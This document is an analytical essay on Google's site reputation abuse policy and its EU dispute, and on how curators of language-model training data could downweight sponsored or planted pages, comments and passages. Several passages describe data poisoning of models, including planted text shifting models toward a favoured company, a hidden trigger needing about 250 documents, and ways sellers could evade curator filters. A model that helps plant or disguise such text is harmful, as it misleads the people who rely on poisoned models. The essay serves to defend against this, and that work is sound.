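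The publishers defended partner content as ordinary income and also objected to how abruptly the penalties worked. A manual demotion could remove a sponsored section from search almost overnight (Stanciuc, *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday*, 2026). The Commission broadly agreed with the publishers, saying the policy affected "a common and legitimate way for publishers to monetise" their sites (JURIST, *EU launches probe into Google's anti-spam policy*, 2025). Teresa Ribera, the competition commissioner, said the concern was fair treatment in search results (SpaceDaily, *EU probes Google over news site rankings despite Trump threats*, 2025).

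Thomas Höppner, the lawyer for the complainants, went further and accused Google of trying to take over affiliate marketing. His evidence, which Kirkwood quotes, is that Google launched its own coupon services directly after penalising its rivals. The timing is suspicious but does not prove a motive. The policy also hit pages about loans, casinos and supplements, and he cites no Google service that stood to gain from those penalties.

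Google called the investigation misguided. It argued that a site should not be able to buy a better ranking, that its policy protected people from scams, and that smaller publishers who compete on the quality of their own work had supported the policy. Google also cited a German court that had dismissed a similar claim and found the policy valid, reasonable and consistently applied.

Google and the publishers were mostly arguing about different pages. Google's examples were payday loans and weight-loss pills, while the publishers talked about coupons and freelance work. They disagree about how many pages of the kind the publishers described were penalised, and nobody has published a count. Kirkwood reports that Google penalised one publisher after it brought its coupons in-house, which suggests that there were at least some. PPC Land quotes a complaint from Lars Lofgren, who had investigated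 Forbes Marketplace, that the Commission was defending big publishers' spam income and ignoring the thousands of independent sites that other changes to Google's ranking had wiped out.

In May 2026 Google proposed to the Commission that it would adjust how it applied the policy to news sites and make the effects more transparent, according to The Next Web's *Google offers EU concessions on news-search ranking* (2026). Google did not publish the full terms. It announced the resulting change on 28 August. From 30 August, manual actions under the policy no longer affect search results for people in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein), though Google can still treat a section of a site separately there. The penalties continue everywhere else, so a rented casino page may be missing from search results in New York but still appear in Frankfurt.

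Google also promised faster and fuller answers to European site owners who ask it to reconsider, with possible mediation if they remain unhappy. It disagreed with the pressure, warning that too broad a reading of the DMA could stop it from dealing with real threats to its search results.

According to The Express Tribune's *Google changes spam policy in EU to avert antitrust fine* (2026), a Commission spokesman welcomed the "repeal" of the policy and promised that the Commission would monitor how Google applied the new version. "Repeal" overstates the change, since separation removes the advantage that made a section worth renting. Google's announcement did not say that the investigation was over, and the 12 months in which the Commission had hoped to finish it ran out in November. Earlier that month, Google began emailing affected sites about the change. Schwartz (2026) reports in *Google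 Email Notifications For Site Reputation Policy Manual Actions No Longer Impact* that some of the emails went to sites whose penalties had already ended.

Critics expect more spam in Europe. *Google's Spam Policy Change Shows the Costs of DMA Compliance*, published by ITIF, an American think tank that opposes the DMA, argues that low-quality pages will now benefit more easily from a reputable site's ranking. This argument gives too little weight to separation, but it may be right about the months before separation takes effect and about any section that Google's systems fail to notice. Nobody has yet published measurements of European results since the change.

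The Commission's July 2026 fine came from a different case, about Google favouring its own services in search results. PPC Land reports the amount as €890 million. Rijo (2026), in *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision*, puts the penalty in the search decision at €460 million. The two cases are easy to confuse because he dates that breach to March 2024, the month Google announced its spam policy.

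### Pages that Google hides

Common Crawl does not use Google's rankings to choose which pages to fetch, so the newspaper's wellness folder could disappear from search results in New York and still supply text to the next open corpus.

Hosts that comply with the policy often leave the pages open to crawlers too. Google recommends a "noindex" tag, an instruction in the page's code that tells search engines not to list it. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Expands Site Reputation Abuse Policy Manual Actions Next Steps* (2025) reports that Google told owners who use the tag not to block the same pages in robots.txt. This is because a crawler has to open the page to read the tag. But the advice also leaves the pages unblocked in robots.txt, the file that most training crawlers check. None of the filtering steps that Ettinger and colleagues describe for Olmo 3 checks for the tag, and an extractor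 that keeps only the body text would discard it.

Other responses do affect training data. When a publisher closes a section and deletes its pages, as seems likely for Time Stamped and AP Buyline, later crawls can't collect them, though older snapshots may still hold copies. A section that moves to a new domain, which Google accepts, loses the old host's rank in Common Crawl's link data. If the publisher follows Google's advice to mark links from the old site as nofollow, the new domain also shouldn't inherit much of that rank, because Common Crawl's crawler respects the attribute.

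European publishers now have less reason to do any of this. Google no longer requires the noindex tag for pages that it has penalised only outside Europe, and adding the tag would also remove them from European results. More rented pages will probably stay online and in search results, where any crawler can find them. Nobody seems to have used the URLs in the DCLM corpus to count how many of its documents came from the three Forbes folders that fell to zero.

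### What a curator could copy

Manual enforcement of the policy relies on information that curators of training data lack, since they have only a page's text, its address and perhaps its date. Google's rule depends on why a page was published, and Google can see which queries lead people to it. If a newspaper article gets nearly all its visitors from searches for "best sleep supplement" and almost none from the paper's front page, Google has some evidence of why the article is there.

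A publisher that loses traffic notices within days and complains, so Google learns about at least some of its mistakes, as in the European case. If a training-data curator wrongly drops a newspaper's cooking section, the newspaper loses no visitors and never finds out. The curator can therefore use a cruder rule, but will get no help in correcting it.

Curators of training data cannot simply use Google's decisions, because Google tells only site owners which sections it has penalised. They could guess which ones from outside data, as SISTRIX did with Forbes. Google has the full list and could use it to choose training text for its own models, but it has not said that it does.

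Google's reviewers consider whether the same text appears on other sites. Of the factors they weigh, this is the easiest for a machine to check, because data pipelines already look for duplicates. A curator could record the number of copies and use it as a warning sign, but it would flag news agency reports as often as advertisements, and Google had to exempt such reports by name.

Automatic separation is a better model for curators than the manual penalties because software only has to detect that one part of a site differs sharply from the rest, without knowing who paid for the pages or why. This method would miss a paid article that closely imitates the newspaper's health reporting.

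## Giving less weight to parts of a trusted host

A curator can give less weight to one part of a trusted host and leave the rest at full weight, if most of the placed text is in a part the curator can identify. A coupon folder is one such part, and so is a blog's comment area if the curator works from the page's code. The same method covers the magnesium article while it stays in the wellness folder. If the newspaper publishes it among the health reports, the curator has to judge the article itself, and sellers write such articles to make that hard.

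### From whole hosts to single passages

| Unit | What the curator needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Host | The domain name | Reporting and paid pages get the same weight |
| Folder or subreddit | The full address | The host can file paid pages elsewhere |
| Author | A byline or account name, which text extraction often discards | A seller can use many names |
| Document | The text | A well-written advertisement scores well |
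| Passage | The page's code, or a classifier that scores short stretches of text | It takes more computing, and a false alarm can cut the middle out of an article |

Weighting part of a site separately, such as a folder or one author's articles, only helps if placed text is more common there than elsewhere. For example, one outside author at a newspaper may have written 300 cooking columns and another 300 articles about a single company's products, all in the same folder. Weighting by folder treats both authors alike, but weighting by author lets a curator keep the cooking columns and drop the product articles.

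There are also too many units for any team to examine by hand. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) counted the hosts in a 200-billion-token sample of Common Crawl and found about 18,500 with more than 1,000 documents and another 14.7 million with fewer.

Learning a weight for each host from the scores of small test models, as the Olmo 3 team did for its topics, would also be difficult. Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) found in *Olmix* that the number of small models needed grows in proportion to the number of partitions, and they settled on $3(m+1)$ models for $m$ partitions. That is 75 models for 24 topics, but about 55,500 for 18,500 hosts. Dividing newspapers into folders would raise the number further.

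Splitting off one folder takes much less computation. Chen and colleagues kept the old proportions among the partitions that had not changed and recalculated only the others. Over five rounds of changes, ending with 64 partitions, this achieved 95 per cent of the improvement they got by starting again each time, and it used 74 per cent fewer small models. If a newspaper were one of 24 partitions and the curator split it into the wellness folder and everything else, their formula would require 12 small models, against 78 for a fresh start.

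However, these weights come from 52 tests of mathematics, code and common-sense question answering. None of them would show whether training had taught a model that magnesium cures insomnia, so a folder full of such claims would not lose weight for containing them.

### Choosing hosts against choosing documents

Shum, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Data Selection*, compared the two directly. Their own method, PreSelect, assumes that a document is good training text if better models predict it better. They took six Llama models, ordered from worst to best by test scores, and measured each model's loss on a document. Loss is a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. If $C_i$ is the loss per character of model $i$, the document's score is the share of model pairs in which the better model had the lower loss:

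$$S=\frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}\mathbf{1}[C_i>C_j]$$

With $N=6$ there are 15 pairs of models, and a document scores 1 if the models' losses on it put all six in the right order. Shum and colleagues scored 900,000 documents, 300 from each of the 3,000 most common hosts. They then trained a fastText classifier on about 200,000 of the highest-scoring documents and 200,000 of the lowest-scoring ones, to score the remaining text with little compute.

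Thrush, Potts and Hashimoto developed the host-level method, which calculates a similar correlation for each host and takes the highest-ranked hosts until it has enough text. A hybrid version trains a page classifier on pages from the good and bad hosts. Shum and colleagues used each method to pick a tenth of a 300-billion-token pool, then trained a 1-billion-parameter model on each selection.

| How the training text was chosen | Average on seven tests |
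|---|---|
| At random | 28.1 |
| Whole hosts | 28.6 |
| Pages, by a classifier trained on good and bad hosts | 29.3 |
| Pages, by the FineWeb-Edu classifier | 31.1 |
| Pages, by the DCLM classifier | 31.2 |
| Pages, by PreSelect | 33.4 |
| Entire pool, with ten times as much training | 31.3 |

Choosing whole hosts gained half a point over choosing at random, which is too little to mean much with models this small. Choosing individual documents gained 5.3 points. Shum and colleagues were testing a competitor's method, but Thrush and colleagues also found that their own approach helped with raw web text and not with text that had already been cleaned.

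About 1,500 hosts filled the whole quota of selected text. The Guardian's share of the text rose from 0.12 to 1.12 per cent and the New York Times's from 0.08 to 0.65 per cent, while Wikipedia, the largest host in the random sample, fell out of the top 15. The method kept a tenth of the pool, so if it had kept every page from a host, that host's share would have grown tenfold. The Guardian's share grew ninefold, so the method must have kept nearly all its pages, including the bad ones.

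Forbes made up 0.43 per cent of the selected text. It was not among the top 15 hosts in the random sample, the smallest of which had 0.06 per cent, so its share grew about sevenfold or more. The pool comes from crawls up to the end of 2022, and Forbes Advisor had been publishing since 2020. Any Forbes Advisor pages in the pool gained as much weight as the magazine's reporting.

A curator might label every page in a wellness folder "placed" and every news page "genuine", then train a classifier on those labels. The hybrid's poor result suggests that this shortcut may work badly. Shum and colleagues blame the hybrid's weakness on this kind of label noise, because good and bad hosts each contain both good and bad pages. The features that raised a page's score in their classifier included the words "Archives", "Navigation" and "Gamercard".

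### Sorting pages by format

Wettig and colleagues sort web pages by topic and by format, regardless of host, with 24 categories of each. The Olmo 3 team used the topics. There are formats for spam and advertisements, for product pages, for organisations' own news (including press releases), and for comment sections and forums. Wettig and colleagues had a large Llama model label sample pages, then trained a small model to imitate it. On pages where the large model was confident, the small one agreed with it on the format 91.8 per cent of the time, and 80.5 per cent of the time in the worst category.

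The table shows the make-up of a cleaned web corpus before and after two common quality filters. The last column shows the mixture that Wettig and colleagues predicted would lead to the best scores on two tests, one of general knowledge and one of common sense.

| Format | Cleaned corpus | After the FineWeb-Edu filter | After the DCLM filter | Predicted best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam and advertisements | 2.2% | 0.5% | 1.4% | 0.0% |
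| Product pages | 11.5% | 4.1% | 2.8% | 5.3% |
| Organisations' news | 3.4% | 2.6% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Comment sections and forums | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% | 6.2% |
| News articles | 9.0% | 6.7% | 3.9% | 3.1% |
| Knowledge articles | 3.6% | 15.2% | 6.9% | 6.2% |
| Tutorials | 3.6% | 6.7% | 5.1% | 20.3% |

Both filters already remove much of the open advertising, though the DCLM filter leaves more than half of it and increases the share of comments. A curator could delete the spam category without hurting scores on these tests. Changing the mixture of formats raised a 1-billion-parameter model's average on nine tests from 51.6 to 53.4, and changing topics as well raised it to 54.6. Adding this step to the DCLM filter also raised the average, from 55.1 to 56.1.

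People have to define the formats. Wettig and colleagues also had software group the pages, and its groups followed topic much more closely than format. In a software-made group about sleep, the magnesium article would sit next to honest articles on insomnia.

Even with the formats, it is not obvious which category the magnesium article would fall into. The spam category covers keyword stuffing and short advertisements, which doesn't describe a fluent 1,000-word article. A "knowledge article" has a neutral style and comes from a moderated platform or "a reputable source", and the classifier uses the page's address as well as its text. The newspaper's name could therefore help the article into a category that both filters favour. Leaving out the address would prevent this, but it also lowered the classifier's accuracy on formats from 91.8 to 88.9 per cent.

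### When dropping a part pays

Let $v$ be the value of one genuine document to the model, $h$ the harm that one placed document does, and $q$ the share of placed documents in a unit. Keeping a unit of $n$ documents is worth

$$n\left[(1-q)v-qh\right]$$

which is negative when

$$q>\frac{v}{v+h}$$

A curator should drop the unit if its share of placed documents is above that limit and keep it if the share is below. If a placed document does four times as much harm as a genuine one does good ($v=1$, $h=4$), the limit is 20 per cent.

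In an example with invented numbers, a host has 1,000,000 documents, of which 30,000 are placed. One partition of 50,000 documents, such as a wellness folder, holds 25,000 of the placed ones. The curator has a filter that catches 80 per cent of placed documents (its recall) and wrongly flags 2 per cent of genuine ones. The net value is the number of genuine documents kept minus four times the number of placed documents kept.

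| Choice | Placed documents removed | Genuine documents lost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 0 | 0 | 850,000 |
| Drop the host | 30,000 | 970,000 | 0 |
| Drop the partition | 25,000 | 25,000 | 925,000 |
| Filter the whole host | 24,000 | 19,400 | 926,600 |
| Filter only inside the partition | 20,000 | 500 | 929,500 |

Only 3 per cent of the host's documents are placed, far below the limit, so dropping the host is the worst choice by a wide margin. It would help only if a placed document did more than 32 times as much harm as a genuine one does good. In the partition, 50 per cent of documents are placed, so dropping it helps when $h$ is greater than $v$.

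The filter does best inside the partition because false alarms are rare there. Outside it, the host has 945,000 genuine documents and 5,000 placed ones, so the filter would catch 4,000 placed documents and wrongly flag 18,900 genuine ones. Deleting the flagged documents does more good than harm only if

$$\frac{q}{1-q}>\frac{f\,v}{r\,h}$$

where $r$ is the recall and $f$ the share of genuine documents wrongly flagged. With these numbers $q$ has to exceed 0.62 per cent, and outside the partition it is 0.53 per cent. A filter that works well in a suspicious folder can therefore do net damage to the rest of the same newspaper.

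The ranking of the choices depends on $h$. Filtering leaves 24,500 genuine documents and 5,000 placed ones in the partition, so dropping the whole partition is better once $h$ exceeds 4.9. At $h=10$, dropping it gives a net value of 895,000, compared with 869,500 for filtering.

The rule is all-or-nothing because it treats every copy of a document as equally valuable. Olmo 3's recipe allows up to seven copies, and the seventh copy of a genuine article probably teaches a model less than the first. A curator who is unsure about the wellness folder could keep all its pages but allow only one copy of each. This would remove the least useful copies of the genuine articles and could cut the magnesium article's weight by up to six-sevenths.

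### What a genuine page is worth

Researchers can estimate the value $v$ by training a model without a source, then testing the model. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) did this for the Pile, a corpus of 22 sources. They grouped the sources into nine categories, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model without each category in turn, and tested the models on 27 sets of questions.

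| Category left out | Share of the corpus removed | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Social | 1% | +0.4 |
| Wikipedia | 2% | –0.3 |
| OpenWeb (an imitation of WebText, chosen through Reddit links) | 7% | –1.4 |
| Books | 7% | –2.7 |
| Common Crawl | 27% | –4.8 |

Removing a small source hardly changed the average score, but removing a source could greatly change the score on its own subject. Without PubMed, a library of medical research, the average fell by 1.2 and the score on biomedical questions fell by 5.8. Longpre and colleagues advised developers to include as many sources as possible. They trained each model only once, so changes of a few tenths mean little.

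Newer tests suggest that the web as a whole still matters but that a developer can do without many famous hosts. *MixtureVitae* (2025) reports one such test, in which a model scored 0.47 on school mathematics problems when trained on the full corpus and 0.41 when trained without its web text. Without the instruction and reasoning data, the score fell to 0.03.

In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) removed whole hosts for a different reason, to respect their owners' wishes. They deleted every page in the FineWeb-Edu corpus from sites that blocked AI crawlers in January 2025, which removed 8 per cent of the tokens. For a third model they also deleted everything from 1,158 news publishers, about 4 per cent more. The models had 1.5 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens.

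| Training text | Average on ten tests |
|---|---|
| Everything | 42.5 |
| Without sites that block AI crawlers | 42.8 |
| Also without 1,158 news publishers | 42.6 |

These differences are smaller than the noise, since the score on one of the ten tests rose from 52.2 to 57.5 after the first deletion. Even on questions about politics and recent events, where newspapers should help most, scores did not drop when the news publishers were removed. Fan and colleagues attribute this to other sites that republish or repeat the same facts. After the first deletion, the share of documents containing a long passage from the New York Times fell only from 0.354 to 0.267 per cent.

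Dropping a host also has a limited effect on sponsored articles and press releases, because copies remain on the other sites that run them.

Fan and colleagues did find some losses that matter to a curator who wants to keep false claims out. Without the sites that block crawlers, the model was worse at resisting facts altered to deceive it, which they link to the loss of newspaper articles. It was also worse on facts from tables and lists, and leaving out the main medical publishers hurt its medical knowledge. A curator who drops trusted hosts to get rid of the magnesium article might therefore make the model more likely to accept the next false article.

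Some developers drop whole hosts. *Apertus* (2025) describes an open multilingual model whose developers deleted a site from all earlier crawls if it now blocks any crawler on their list. They did this to respect site owners' consent, but the rule would also remove a sponsored article from 2021 along with the reporting around it.

van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-NL Public Corpus*, explain why a Dutch project left out Reddit. They feared that the site might be "rich with discriminatory, offensive or outdated opinions", and they don't mention seeding. They also want a model that interprets documents users give it, with less need for a large store of knowledge of its own, which lowers the value of Reddit's text to them. They left out Wikipedia because of its licence and partly replaced it with Dutch sentences made from Wikidata, a free database of facts. They report no comparison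 with a model trained on Reddit, so the cost of that choice is unknown.

An ordinary page may become more valuable as developers gain computing power. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, trained models on a random 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl and on five filtered versions of it. The strictest version, filtered like the DCLM corpus, kept 2.1 per cent of the text. The unfiltered sample gave the worst results of the six when computing power was low, but the best with models of 330 million parameters or more trained on the same text many times. Large models even benefited from extra documents whose words the researchers had shuffled.

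They estimate that once a training run reaches about $10^{30}$ calculations, training on a filtered subset will not beat training on the whole 240-trillion-token archive. If developers respond by loosening their filters, more placed text will get through along with everything else. Under the break-even rule, a higher $v$ raises the share of placed text a curator should tolerate.

Mohri and colleagues measured only how well models predict other text. They note as an exception that "non-factual content that looks identical to high-quality data" could do real harm, though they did not find much of it in Common Crawl. A well-written paid article fits that description, and a prediction test would not reveal the harm because a false sentence can be as fluent as a true one.

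Measuring $v$ for a single folder is harder. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes testing each candidate source for midtraining by training small models on an even mix of established data and the new source. It also describes tracing sudden jumps in the training loss to particular batches of text and building filters for the faults found. At 1,000 tokens per document, the example's partition of 50,000 documents would supply about 50 million tokens. Filling the new source's half of a 10-billion-token trial would take a hundred passes through the partition, and the result would be a poor guide to the effect of a single pass.

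### The harm of a placed page

Nobody has measured $h$, and the experiments with planted text suggest that it isn't constant. Cutting the highest dose of planted text tenfold barely reduced the shift towards the favoured company in the largest base model that Graf and colleagues trained, but halved it in the smallest. Dropping the partition in the example cuts the placed text sixfold, but the harm might fall by much less if the model has already had more than enough text to learn the claim.

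Real campaigns are far smaller than those doses, and at low doses each document may have more effect. The example also combines 30,000 documents from many sellers making unrelated claims. If 50 companies had each placed 600 articles, removing five-sixths would leave each with about 100, which might or might not be enough to teach a model anything.

The limit should also depend on the kind of harm. Dropping the partition would leave 5,000 placed documents. If one attacker had written them all to plant the same hidden trigger, that would still be twenty times the 250 or so needed. A false claim about a drug dose could hurt someone, whereas an undeserved hotel recommendation mostly wastes money. A curator might therefore set $h$ at 50 for medical pages and 2 for travel pages, which gives limits of 2 per cent and 33 per cent.

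Estimating $q$ requires labels, which are scarce. For the partition in the example, a random sample of 100 pages would be plenty, since about 50 of them, give or take 5, would be placed pages, well above the limit of 20. Labeling 100 pages on each of the 18,500 large hosts that Wettig and colleagues counted would take 1.85 million labels, and doing so for the 14.7 million small ones would take up to 1.47 billion. Most of these hosts won't have been divided into folders yet.

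The labeller also needs to know who paid for the text. The text itself often doesn't show this, as r/biohackers' moderators found. The best evidence is a "sponsored" label in the page's code, which text extraction tends to remove.

The Dutch project shows that software can recover such details at scale. For a related corpus called C5, van Oort and colleagues describe a program that searches the full code of each page in seven Common Crawl snapshots for notices of Creative Commons licences, which let others reuse a work. It records whether each notice is in the page's head, body or footer, and whether any notices conflict. The result covers 147.7 million documents. A curator could search for "sponsored" or "paid partnership" in the same way.

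Searching a page for a "sponsored" label can produce false matches, because the label may belong to an advertisement beside an honest article. The GPT-NL team had a similar problem with licences, since a licence in the footer sometimes covers only the site's icons. They therefore accepted only notices in the header or footer, and dropped hosts whose pages didn't carry a suitable licence. A curator looking for paid articles would probably need to do the opposite and ignore labels in the header and footer, since a label on every page doesn't show which articles are paid.

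### Separating comments from the page

Comments are the easiest part of a site to identify, because the page's code usually marks where they begin. Dropping the whole document also wastes the most text when the problem is a comment, since a planted comment of 37 words may sit under 1,000 words of reporting.

Graf and colleagues propose three defences for developers. The first is to remove all comments during extraction or filter them more strictly than other text, for example by quality or age. The second is to record where text came from and flag or downweight pages that let anyone post without an account. By their figures, this would affect under 1 per cent of all pages. The third is to compare saved copies of a page over time and treat comments added since the last crawl as riskier.

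They tested none of these, and each has a drawback. Removing all comments would discard useful training data. The flag for open comment forms misses a seeder who registers an account, and it penalizes a page's author for the site's settings. The comparison over time works only if the crawler has saved the page at least twice, and it can't flag a comment that was already there on the first visit. It would help with a popular post whose author later adds a link to an app, but not with paid articles, because a news article has no earlier version to compare when the crawler first finds it.

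Site owners can reduce the problem by requiring accounts, limiting how often each visitor can post and looking for repetitive comments. Most pages with comments run on WordPress, so changing its default settings could help more than anything a single curator could do.

Passages inside an article are harder to separate because no code marks them. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes removing individual tokens instead of whole documents to keep medical knowledge out of models. For the same loss of medical knowledge, removing tokens did less damage to everything else the model learned. In the largest models, it reduced medical ability as much as a 7,000-fold cut in computing power would have, compared with about 30-fold for removing documents.

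Filtering out individual passages works for a subject with its own vocabulary, but an advertisement for magnesium uses the same words as an honest article about it. A filter that removed every passage on magnesium would also delete the evidence against the advertisement's claim. Passage-level filtering may work better for repeated slogans, invented brand names and affiliate notices, which a program can recognise without deciding whether a claim is true.

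### When sellers move

Sellers respond to rules that cost them money. Suppose a curator drops the wellness folder in the example and sellers move all 25,000 placed articles to the main section. The main section then has 945,000 genuine documents and 30,000 placed ones, so 3.1 per cent of it is placed, far below the 20 per cent limit. The curator is still dropping the wellness folder, which now contains only 25,000 genuine documents. The net value falls to 825,000, compared with 850,000 if the curator drops nothing.

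If only a share $m$ of the placed articles moves, dropping the folder still pays as long as

$$(1-m)\times 25{,}000\times 4>25{,}000$$

that is, until three-quarters of them have left. A curator who samples the folder again before each new model will notice the change. The filter over the whole host is unaffected by a move, because it works on the text, but a seller can defeat that by rewriting.

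Sellers can also change the format of their pages. In the mixture that Wettig and colleagues predicted would be best, product pages get less than half their natural share and tutorials get more than five times theirs. A company that rewrote its product page as "How to fall asleep faster in five steps" would benefit from both adjustments, and the classifier would correctly label the new page a tutorial.

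Sellers have more trouble knowing when to move their content if they are targeting training data rather than search. Google's penalties show up in a publisher's traffic, but a training corpus gives no such signal, so a seller may keep paying for a folder that a laboratory dropped a year ago. Open projects are easier to evade than the leading laboratories because sellers can read their published recipes, while the laboratories can change how they weight sources without telling anyone.

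But many sellers will have moved their pages already because of Google, and the disguise that Lofgren recommends, filing paid pages in the host's ordinary folders, works on a curator too. This is harder for the seller, because the newspaper has to let the article in among its reporting and may want an editor to read it first. An editor who asks for evidence that magnesium cures insomnia would do more than any of these weights to keep the claim out of a model.
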